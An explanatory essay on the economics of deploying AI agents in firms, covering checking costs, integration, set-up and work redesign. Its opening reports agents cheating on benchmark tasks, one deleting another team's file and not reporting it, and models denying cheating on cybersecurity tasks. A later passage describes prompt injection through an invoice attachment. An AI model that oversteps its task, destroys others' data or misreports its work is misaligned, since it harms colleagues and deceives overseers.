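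In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Anyone who checked only the free space would have approved the work.

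A firm can respond to rates like these by switching models, which is easier than replacing a robot. But the rates come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and models could cheat more or less often on a particular firm's tasks.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is easy but doesn't work well. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The institute defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid. It used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed cases. Firms that plan to have one model check another face the same risk.

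Human reviewers also miss errors. An article by TinyFish describes research in which larger language models gave plausible wrong answers that their human supervisors often overlooked. It also cites a Princeton study of 12 leading models over 18 months, in which reliability "barely budged" while capability rose quickly. Both studies mostly concern older models, and OpenAI's success rates have doubled since March. Still, a model that is wrong less often can be harder to supervise, because a reviewer who has passed 50 good reports in a row is unlikely to read the next one as carefully.

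### How much checking agents get

The best evidence on how firms handle unreliable automation comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 people who worked on them, 86 of whom had an agent in use or on trial. Of those agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

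Limiting an agent to ten steps is a crude but effective way to reduce compounding errors. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes ten steps correctly about 60% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. The teams also restricted the damage an agent could do, for example by letting it write bug reports for engineers but not change the system. In most of the case studies, the builders set the sequence of steps in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own work.

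People did most of the checking. Among builders who answered the question, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to judge the output, 52% had an AI model judge it, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used people. Some had the model score its confidence in each answer, then sent the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest to experts. This lowers the average cost of checking while keeping some human review, provided the model gives low scores to the answers that are wrong.

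Some teams found that a newer model broke an agent that had worked well with the old one, and they kept both models running. Switching to a newer model can therefore lower an agent's success rate, so the firm has to test the agent again.

These results are a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. They come partly from the researchers' own professional networks, and only 31 builders answered the question about checking. Pan and colleagues treat the percentages as evidence of how builders work rather than as fixed rates. Better models should let firms allow agents more than ten steps at a time. The reasons for keeping people involved will probably last longer, because many teams had no other way to tell whether the work was right.

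### Where checking is cheap

The cost of checking varies far more between tasks than the cost of running an agent. In the table, the agent costs $5 to run and succeeds 80% of the time, a person would do the task for $100, and an uncaught failure costs $1,000. Only the check changes, and its figures are invented.

| How the firm checks the work | Example | Cost of a check | Failures caught | Average cost |
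|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer tests it | Code that has a good set of tests | $1 | 95% | $35 |
| A person reads it faster than they could write it | A bug report for an engineer | $20 | 90% | $63 |
| A person must redo most of the work | An analysis from scattered records | $80 | 90% | $123 |
| Nobody can tell until later | An insurance approval | none | none | $205 |

The same agent can save money on one task and waste it on another. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which builders get quick automatic feedback, because they can check whether a program compiles and passes its tests. The builders of one insurance agent learned about its mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

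Agents are probably better at work that is easy to check, as well as cheaper to supervise. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a way to recognise success. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, added tasks that call for judgment to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Work that is hard to check therefore has a lower *p* as well as a higher *c*.

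Being able to check the work isn't enough by itself. Engineers can test the code that runs a finished model, yet OpenAI's agents wrote it successfully only a quarter of the time. Tests also catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and an agent can cheat by exploiting the tests.

A firm can pay to move a task up the table, and the economics resemble those of a robot's fixtures. If a set of automatic tests costs $10,000 to write and cuts the cost of each check from $20 to $2, it pays for itself after about 560 tasks. Pan and colleagues heard of teams that spent months collecting and labelling examples to test an agent against. A large insurer can spread that cost over thousands of claims, which a small broker doesn't have. A software company that sells the same agent to many brokers could spread the cost across them if their claims are similar enough for the same tests to work.

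On this account, agents should spread first in software, and then in work where an expert can approve a draft quickly and mistakes stay inside the firm. The 2025 survey is broadly consistent with this. Just over half of the deployed agents served the firm's own employees, and the interviewed teams often started there because errors did less harm. But builders named finance and banking about as often as technology, so firms can clearly start using agents without results that a computer can test. Those firms could begin by having a person check the result of every short run. To let agents work unattended for longer, they would need a cheaper way to find mistakes, and insurance, medicine and research strategy will probably be among the last fields to have one.

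## Connecting AI agents to a firm's systems

Before an AI agent can do a firm's work, it needs access to the firm's records, permission to change them and some account of how the firm likes things done. Unlike a robot, it doesn't need a gripper or safety fence. People who expect agents to spread slowly think this setup will take months of skilled labour at each firm. Others think agents will soon do most of it themselves.

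### One agent, from purchase to daily use

Suppose a distributor of plumbing parts buys an agent to settle invoice disputes. A customer writes that it paid for 500 valves and received 480. The agent has to find the invoice, the order and the delivery record, work out whether the customer is right, and issue a credit or explain why there won't be one.

The three records are probably in three different programs. Popular accounting programs usually have an interface that lets other software read and change their records, and the agent's maker may already sell a *connector*, a small program that uses it. The distributor's warehouse program dates from 2004 and may have no such interface, and the delivery record may be a scan of a form the driver signed. The data also need cleaning, because the agent may miss some of a builder's orders if the builder's name is spelled three different ways. *Why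 Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten papers on how organisations adopt AI, and all ten raised problems with data quality or availability.

Someone must then decide what the agent may see and do. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller companies, recommends giving an agent its own identity instead of an employee's login, only the access it needs, and credentials the firm can revoke. It describes agents that can only read and draft, agents that prepare changes for a person to approve, and agents that handle standard cases alone and pass the rest to a person. The distributor could let its agent draft replies for a month, then propose credits, and later issue credits under $200 by itself.

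Koch and Wellbrock argue that a firm that buys a model still can't outsource its knowledge of how its invoices and customer exceptions actually work. For example, a clerk who used to handle disputes knew that one builder always miscounts, and that the sales director lets the biggest customer win any dispute over less than $200, but no program contains this knowledge.

The distributor needs to test whether the agent has learned the rules. It could run the agent on 300 old disputes and compare the results with the clerks' decisions. But clerks make mistakes and settle similar cases differently, so a manager has to review the cases where the agent and the clerks disagreed and decide which answer was right.

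The security review matters because this agent reads messages from strangers and can give away money. Someone could hide an instruction in an attachment telling the agent to approve a credit, an attack called *prompt injection*. A $200 limit on credits, enforced by the accounting program, protects the distributor better than telling the agent to be careful.

If the agent wrongly grants a $4,000 credit, the distributor loses the money unless its contract makes the vendor pay. The distributor also has to explain the decision to its auditor. Yu and her colleagues interviewed 16 people who work in or study medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One said that a person's mistake usually has some explanation, such as carelessness, but "if the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain."

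Once the agent is in daily use, someone has to track how often staff overrule it, how much it costs to run and which cases it passes on. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the distributor has to rerun its 300 tests.

### Set-up and upkeep

Most of these steps include some work the maker can do once for all its customers, some that each firm has to do itself, and some that is ongoing.

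| Step | The maker does once | Each firm does at the start | The firm keeps doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to software | Connectors for common programs | Connecting old or customised programs | Repairs after updates |
| Data | Tools for matching records | Matching its own records | Fixing new errors |
| Permissions | Ways to set limits | Choosing the limits | Changing them as duties change |
| Unwritten rules | Rules common to a trade | Writing down its own habits | Updating them |
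| Tests | General tests of the agent | Collecting and judging old cases | Adding cases, retesting each new model |
| Security | Review of the product | Review of the installation | Review after each big change |
| Legal responsibility | A standard contract | Negotiating it and naming a person in charge | Dealing with mistakes |
| Monitoring | Software that records what the agent does | Choosing what to watch | Watching it |

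Upkeep matters more than it might seem. In the previous section's example, an agent that succeeded on 80% of $100 tasks saved $37 a task after the costs of checking and mistakes. The table shows how long the distributor would take to recover the set-up cost if it paid $60,000 to set up the agent and $10,000 a year for upkeep.

| Change | 500 disputes a year | 10,000 disputes a year |
|---|---|---|
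| None | 7.1 years | 2 months |
| Agent costs nothing to run | 5.5 years | just under 2 months |
| Upkeep costs half as much | 4.4 years | 2 months |
| Set-up costs a quarter as much | 1.8 years | half a month |

The larger firm would probably pay more for set-up, because it has more systems to connect, but it could pay ten times as much and still recover the money in under two years. Cheap set-up makes the biggest difference for the smaller firm. But below about 270 disputes a year, the savings don't cover the upkeep, so the agent loses money even if the set-up is free.

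### The bakery that should not buy a camera

The most careful estimates of such costs concern an older kind of AI, *computer vision*, which recognises things in images, such as faults in a product or shadows on an X-ray. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 visual tasks that American workers do and asked people familiar with the work how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate and compared it with the workers' pay. They based the engineering costs on one real project, which took six months and $1,765,000 to build and cost $242,840 a year to maintain. At those prices, automation would save firms money on only 23% of the visual work, measured by pay.

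"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients is about 6% of a baker's duties, so a system that did it perfectly would save around $14,000 a year.

Svanberg and colleagues also tried a much cheaper scenario, with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team. Set-up then costs $165,000 and maintenance $122,840 a year, and the share worth automating rises to 49%. Over the five years they expect a system to last, the total at their discount rate is about $720,000, and maintenance makes up more than three-quarters of it. The bakery's savings over the same period are worth about $65,000. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by members of the same team, adds that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

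*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that also lets a system do only part of a task, estimates that the visual work worth automating accounts for 10.8% of the pay for all visual work if each firm builds its own system, and 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group share one. The first figure is lower than the earlier estimate of 23% because the method changed.

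The jump to 96.7% probably overstates what sharing can do. In the model, a developer trains a system once and every firm with a comparable task can use it, so the cost of fitting it to each bakery's flour bins and lighting largely disappears. The Brookings article says ready-made models still need customising for each user. Svanberg and colleagues expected that reaching so many small buyers would take a large sales effort, which would slow adoption.

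Since then, ready-made models have made much of the custom work unnecessary. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that 70% of the agents in regular use run on off-the-shelf models that builders direct with written instructions, without further training. This brings many firms' costs close to or below those in Svanberg's cheap scenario. A baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a general model whether it looks spoiled, at almost no cost, but taking the photograph takes about as long as looking at the flour. A model does save work on an invoice dispute, because the evidence is already on a computer.

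Ready-made tools sometimes beat custom ones. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. She kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it until she got what she wanted. But she would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, since it did not remember her clients' preferences or learn from her corrections. For those contracts, she wanted a good system fitted to her firm.

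### Do 95% of pilots fail?

*The GenAI Divide* is better known for claiming that 95% of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Challapally and his colleagues wrote it for Project NANDA at MIT. The evidence for the 95% figure is weak, but many people have since repeated it as a failure rate for pilots.

The 95% comes from answers about custom or specialised tools. Out of every 100 organisations:

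- 40 had not evaluated such a tool
- 40 had evaluated one but not run a pilot
- 15 had run a pilot without reaching successful use
- 5 had succeeded

Of every 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and 5 succeeded, which is a quarter of those that ran one. The 95% that did not succeed includes the 80 that never ran a pilot. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50 in 100 ran a pilot and 40 succeeded.

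The definition of success was also strict. A specialised tool counted only if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money, or one whose effect nobody had measured, counted as a failure, though neither case means the return was zero.

The sample was small. The team interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. If the 5% comes from the interviews, it represents about three organisations. Even if the sample were random, three out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate".

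Timing may have lowered the figure further. The research ran from January to June 2025, and large firms reported taking nine months or more to move from a pilot to full use. A pilot that such a firm started in late 2024 could have been going well and still not have counted.

The project also had a stake in the finding. NANDA stands for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture, according to a summary on the site thinkdigital.travel, and the report recommends AI agents with lasting memory to fix the failures it describes. Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, based on 150 interviews. That measure of success is narrower than the report's, and the interview count is nearly three times the number of organisations in the report's interview sample.

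The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) reports a similar rate for pilots from a larger poll, Deloitte's survey of more than 3,000 executives. The match with NANDA's quarter may be a coincidence, because executives can more easily describe their firm's overall record than count its pilots, and a headline can fail to distinguish the two. A quarter is also not obviously a bad rate, because firms run pilots partly to find out cheaply which ideas don't work.

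NANDA's more modest findings are easier to believe, such as that a chatbot is easier to start using than a tool that has to fit into a firm's procedures. The best mid-sized firms went from pilot to full use in 90 days on average, about a third of the time large firms took. A large firm has more disputes to spread the cost over, but it has more old systems to connect and more people who must agree.

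Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 successful AI deployments in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*. In 77% of them, the hardest problems were managing change, data quality and redesigning processes rather than the technology, according to a summary by the software vendor MCPBundles, *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*. The sample can't show how often projects fail, and it probably understates technical problems because it excludes projects whose agents never worked.

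### AI companies now sell the integration

NANDA's interviews suggested that projects with an outside partner succeeded about twice as often as those a firm built alone. AI companies now act as such partners themselves, placing *forward deployed engineers* with customers to build a working system on the customer's premises and with the customer's data. These engineers do much the same work as robot integrators, except that they work for the company that makes the product they install.

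In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate company, OpenAI Deployment Co., to connect AI agents to firms' systems and raised $4 billion for it, according to Zhao Ying on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. The company first bought Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers, and after another purchase it had several hundred. A team usually has one to five engineers, who stay with a client for months or even years.

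Anthropic's counterpart is Ode, a $1.5 billion venture with the private-equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman that has about 160 senior engineers, according to Parekh's newsletter (2026). That is over $9 million per engineer, so the partners must expect it to grow a lot. IBM has also brought engineers trained by OpenAI into its consulting business (Greiner 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

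None of these companies publishes typical project prices. As a rough guess, if an engineer costs the customer $400,000 a year, a team of three for six months costs $600,000, ten times the distributor's set-up budget. Such projects will go mostly to large firms. Private-equity owners could be an exception, because they own many mid-sized companies and can apply what a team learned at one company to the next.

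The Spanish bank BBVA was one of the early customers. A team there had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk, Zhao writes, but its accuracy was below 60%. An OpenAI engineer showed the team a different design, in which some agents check the work of others, and accuracy rose to 80%. If accuracy here means the share of cases the tool gets right, that improvement would turn a loss into a saving in the previous section's example, where an agent had to succeed about 61% of the time to be worth using. The account comes from the bank and OpenAI, which are business partners, but it fits Pan and colleagues' finding that builders got reliable agents mainly through the design of the whole system.

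All this hiring is evidence that integration is still hard. The companies with the best agents are paying people to do this work, even though they could use their own agents at cost. They may have other reasons, though. Parekh points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public, so quick revenue from big customers is worth a lot to them now. Their engineers also surely use agents for much of the coding, so a team of three may be doing work that once took ten.

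### Agents that connect themselves

The main objection to these costs is that much of integration is software work, which agents do well. A connector is a small program that is easy to test, for example by checking whether it fetches the right invoice. In Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A firm that can do that can probably also build a connector to a 2004 warehouse program.

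An agent may not need a connector. AI companies sell agents that look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard, so an agent could look up a delivery in the old warehouse program the way the clerk did. Firms have already used *robotic process automation*, software that follows a fixed series of clicks, but it works only as long as the screens stay the same, much as a conventional robot works only if the part is in its place. An agent that can read the screen can find a button that has moved, while a robot needs a camera and a good deal of engineering to find a part that has moved.

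The other big advantage of AI agents is that a firm can copy their setup. A factory that wants a second robot cell has to buy a second arm, gripper and set of fixtures, even if the design is free. If the distributor's 40 branches use the same programs, it can set the agent up once and pay only to run and check it at the other 39. But if it bought those branches from 40 different owners and never merged their systems, it has to repeat much of the work at each one.

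Security review can be harder when an agent works through the screen. The distributor could build a connector that only reads invoices and proposes credits under $200, whereas a clerk's login lets the agent do everything the clerk can. Koch and Wellbrock advise against running an agent permanently under a human identity, and cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. A separate account with fewer rights would solve most of these problems, provided the old program allows one.

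Makers of humanoid robots also argue that their machines can fit into factories with few changes. The argument is stronger for AI agents, because they can press buttons on a screen without needing hands.

Human employees already fit human workplaces, but they still cost money to bring in. The distributor gives a new clerk a login, explains the rules, sets a limit on credits and checks the first few weeks of work. An agent that did all its own technical work would still need roughly the same help, which takes days or weeks of other people's time instead of months of engineering. The distributor could do this work once for any number of copies of the agent. It would also have more reason to test carefully, because an agent that misunderstands a rule gets every such dispute wrong at every branch, while a clerk gets only a few wrong.

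### What stays with the firm

Suppose the distributor's next agent can do all the technical work. It writes the connectors and matches the three spellings of the builder's name. It then reads five years of disputes and lists 40 rules that the clerks seem to have followed. The sales director removes six that were mistakes the clerks kept making and adds three that never appeared in the records. This review might take an afternoon, whereas writing the rules from scratch would have taken weeks.

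Someone at the company still has to choose the credit limit, decide which old decisions were right and answer for the results. The agent can make proposals, but it can't bind the company. The sales director may want to keep customers happy while the finance director wants to collect the money. The clerk used to handle this conflict case by case, but an agent needs the directors to agree on a rule. These tasks take little time, but they fall to busy people, and improving the agent's coding ability won't get them done.

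Human approval is the most expensive of these jobs if firms have to keep doing it indefinitely. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. The share of these firms that let automated tests alone approve some changes to their live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month is probably due partly to differences in who answered, and the figures combine firms that already do this with firms that only plan to. Still, they give no sign that firms are rushing to drop human approval.

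In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue who reported scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. If agents were already removing most of the set-up cost, smaller firms should be benefiting most. The survey is only weak evidence against the idea that agents already integrate themselves, because the comparison covers a single year, in which agents improved a great deal, and "smaller" includes companies with hundreds of millions in revenue.

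Vendors could take over some of the remaining work. A vendor that serves hundreds of distributors could supply the tests and the trade's usual rules, and charge for each dispute the agent settles correctly. It could also promise to repay wrongly granted credits, which would spare the distributor much of the checking. Like a supplier that rents out robots and charges by the part, the vendor would want customers with many ordinary disputes, and it would probably leave the unusual ones to the clerk.

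## Redesigning work around a new technology

A firm can connect an agent to its systems, test it and run it cheaply, and still gain little, because the agent does only part of a job and the customer has to wait until the whole job is done. To gain more, the firm usually has to change what other people do. Factories faced the same problem with electric motors, and most of them took decades to solve it.

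### Faster quotes, the same manager

Suppose the plumbing distributor also prepares price quotes for builders. Each quote takes five working days. A clerk spends one day drafting it, a supplier takes two to confirm the stock, and the quote spends two in the sales manager's queue for approval. If an agent drafts quotes instantly, a builder waits four days instead of five, and a better agent cannot shorten the wait further.

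Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times as fast.

| Step's share of the time | Step twice as fast | Step ten times as fast | Step instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

Doubling the speed of a step that takes half the time helps more than making a 20% step instant.

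The later steps also have limited capacity. Say the clerks draft 30 quotes a day. The manager needs six minutes to approve each one and has four hours a day for approvals, enough for 40. The distributor has been turning builders away, so it has the agent draft 100 quotes a day. It can send only 40 of them, a third more than before, and the other 60 join the manager's queue. After ten working days, 600 quotes are waiting, which is 15 days of approvals. With two days for the stock check, a new request now takes about 17 days, more than three times as long as before the firm bought the agent.

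The distributor could fix this by letting the agent send quotes under $5,000 without approval. If 80 of the 100 quotes are that small, the manager approves the other 20 in two hours and all 100 go out. If one in 50 of the unapproved quotes contains a mistake that costs $300, the firm loses $480 a day. But if a quarter of the 60 extra quotes become orders with a profit of $200 each, it gains $3,000 a day. The mistakes would have to cost nearly $1,900 each to cancel the gain.

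This change works with the current agent, but it requires a manager who will give up a say in four out of five quotes and a supplier who can keep up with the extra stock checks.

Programmers have met the same limit. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which large gains on individual tasks carried over only imperfectly to final output, because the human steps that followed were still bottlenecks. A related paper it cites finds the largest gains where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row. One reason is that handing work between an agent and a person takes time. If each handover takes ten minutes, an agent that does the first, third and fifth steps of a six-step job hands work to people three times, which takes at least 30 minutes. An agent that does the first three steps hands work over once, which takes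 ten. A firm can sometimes move from the first arrangement to the second just by reordering the steps.

### How factories went electric

The best-known account of a slow redesign is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Economists were wondering at the time why computers had not yet raised productivity, and David compared the computer with the electric motor.

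In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, belts and layout. Later, factories used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" stayed in fashion until the 1920s, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

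The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine. Factories no longer had to place machines where the shafts ran, so they could arrange them in the order the product moved. They could build on one floor, with lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to hold up the shafts. They could also rewire one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the extra output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy that motors saved.

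Suppose power is 3% of a factory's costs and labour is 40%. A motor that halves the power bill saves 1.5% of total costs, while a new layout that produces the same output with a quarter less labour saves 10%.

Factory owners had a good reason to wait before switching to electric power, though. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay, quotes David's explanation, the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". For example, an owner might have a steam-powered plant that costs $500,000 a year to run. A new electric plant would cost $400,000 a year to run and $1.2 million to build. Interest and wear on the building would add 12% of the construction cost each year, or $144,000, bringing the annual total to $544,000, which is $44,000 more than the cost of running the old plant.

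- The first owner's plant is sound. Switching would raise the yearly cost from $500,000 to $544,000, so this owner keeps the old plant.
- The second owner's plant is worn out, and another like it would cost $1 million. That makes $620,000 a year for the old design against $544,000 for the electric one, so this owner switches.

Electric plants therefore spread only as fast as old plants wore out or new demand called for more factories. Investment in new plants was plentiful in the 1920s, and electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for some three decades. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

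Redesign was one of several causes of the surge. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914. The United States also closed off mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% faster than prices over a decade, which gave owners another reason to save labour. Ford's assembly line was also spreading. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination, and nobody can say how much of the 5% would have come from motors and new layouts alone.

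### A warehouse built for robots

Amazon reorganized its warehouses around robots, roughly as factories had reorganized around unit drive. In an ordinary warehouse, a worker walks along the shelves to collect each item. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which made low, wheeled robots that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker who stays in one place.

If a worker spends half of each shift walking and a fifth of it taking items off shelves, a perfect robot hand would raise output by 25%, while robots that bring the shelves to the worker would double it. Moving shelves is also easier for a robot because it doesn't have to grip anything. But the firm has to change the building. The robots navigate by floor markers, and people normally stay out of the area where they drive. Keeping people out also removes most of the safety problem that cobots have.

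Analysts at Deutsche Bank estimated in 2016 that the robots had cut operating costs by about 20% in the Amazon warehouses that had them. The time to process an order had fallen from over an hour to about 15 minutes, and the buildings held about 50% more stock because the shelves could stand closer together. These are outside estimates, and Amazon is an extreme case because it can repeat one layout in many buildings and had enough orders to keep each one busy.

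### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Firms spend money on redesign before they benefit from it, and most of that money goes on things that don't appear in their accounts as assets, such as new procedures, training and software fixes. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) works out how this affects productivity statistics. In a *productivity J-curve*, measured productivity falls or stalls while firms invest in reorganising, then rises.

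Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million worth of goods a year.

1. In the first year, ten employees stop making goods and redesign the work. Output falls to $9 million, so measured output per employee falls by 10%, from $100,000 to $90,000.
2. The ten employees have made something, though. If the new procedures are worth $1 million to the firm, true output is still $10 million. The statistics count the ten salaries but not the procedures.
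3. In the second year, all 100 employees use the new procedures and produce $11.5 million. Measured output per employee jumps by 28%, from $90,000 to $115,000. True output rose by 15%, and part of that is the return on the $1 million.

The statistics understate productivity growth early in a new technology's adoption and overstate it later. If firms eventually invest a steady amount each year, the two errors cancel out.

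Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use share prices to estimate the investment that company accounts leave out. If a firm buys $1 million worth of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they infer that it also built about $2 million worth of unrecorded assets. When they add such assets for computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 is 15.9% above the official level. In a working-paper version, they estimate that AI's effect is small but growing. The method depends on investors being right on average, and share prices can also rise because of hype or because a firm has few competitors.

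In this model, part of the early productivity loss is only apparent, because the firm is producing assets that nobody counts. A firm can also lose real output because its new process works badly at first. From outside, both kinds of loss look the same as the result of a plain mistake. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions two reversals. Tesla admitted that too much automation had held up production of its Model 3 car, and the Swedish payments firm Klarna replaced many employees with chatbots, then had to hire people back because the quality was poor. A fall in productivity is therefore weak evidence for a J-curve until productivity rises again.

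### American factories that adopted AI

McElheran and her colleagues looked for both halves of the curve in American manufacturing. They worked with the Census Bureau, which asked plants in 2021 about their use of AI in jobs such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI mostly made predictions or recognised images. About 23% of plants used any AI. The average plant had 170 employees and was 29 years old.

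The team combined the answers into an index and measured differences in standard deviations, a common yardstick for a typical gap between plants. They estimated the early loss in three ways:

| Method | Early effect on productivity of one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Comparing plants in 2021, allowing for size, industry, other software, management and equipment | −1.33% |
| Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
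| Using managers' answers about AI expertise to isolate the effect of AI | about −44% |

The third method accounts for the fact that plants choose whether to use AI. It relies on whether a plant's manager reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, assuming that this affects AI use but has no other link to productivity. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on that expertise, about 3% of the sample.

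A loss of 44% is hard to believe as a typical result, and the team does not treat it as one. The matching estimate for profit is a loss of about $11 million, the entire profit of an average plant in the sample. The paper is also still marked preliminary. If managers who reported no lack of expertise also ran their plants differently in some way the survey missed, the figure could be badly off. In two groups where the managers' answers did not predict AI use, job shops and firms with a single plant, the team found no link between the answers and productivity, which is what should happen if the method is sound. All three methods show that productivity fell, but the size of the fall remains very uncertain.

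The losses appear to be partly real. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short run, as expected of factories in the middle of a reorganisation. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many of them dropped management routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers, and dropping these routines is estimated to explain about half of the older plants' loss.

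Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 eventually grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker than other manufacturers. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% in a period when the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. But the comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it covers only those that survived the dip, and the data don't show when AI began to benefit them.

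### Large companies' profits

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tested the idea on 510 of America's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2025. They used GPT-5-mini to score the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report to the regulator, from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI is central to the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4.

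They then compared each company with itself in other years and with other companies in the same year. The table shows the difference in net profit margin (the share of revenue left as profit) compared with a score of 1.

| Stage of AI use | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Exploring | +2.8 points | −1.7 points |
| 3: Pilot | +2.7 points | −2.7 points |
| 4: In production | +4.3 points | +2.4 points |
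| 5: Deep integration | +5.0 points | +12.6 points |

Outside technology, profit margins fall and then rise across the stages of AI adoption. The loss of 2.7 points is large against an average margin of 12% across the whole sample, but the estimates of both the loss and the later gain are uncertain. When the team allowed for events that affected a whole sector in a given year, the loss shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The gain at the top stage grew to 15 points, but only 19 non-technology companies ever reached that stage. The team describes all of these results as correlations. Companies with rising profits may simply have more money to spend on AI, or more successes to promote in their annual reports.

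The study found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee, its measure of productivity. Profit can rise while revenue per employee stays the same. For example, if a company with $100 million in revenue uses agents in place of $3 million worth of outside contractors, its margin rises by three percentage points. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure. Still, the J-curve is a theory about productivity, and this study supports it only for profit.

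### Where the saved time goes

If faster steps produce results only when work is redesigned, workers who have AI tools but mostly unchanged jobs should see little effect on their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found this in Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching.

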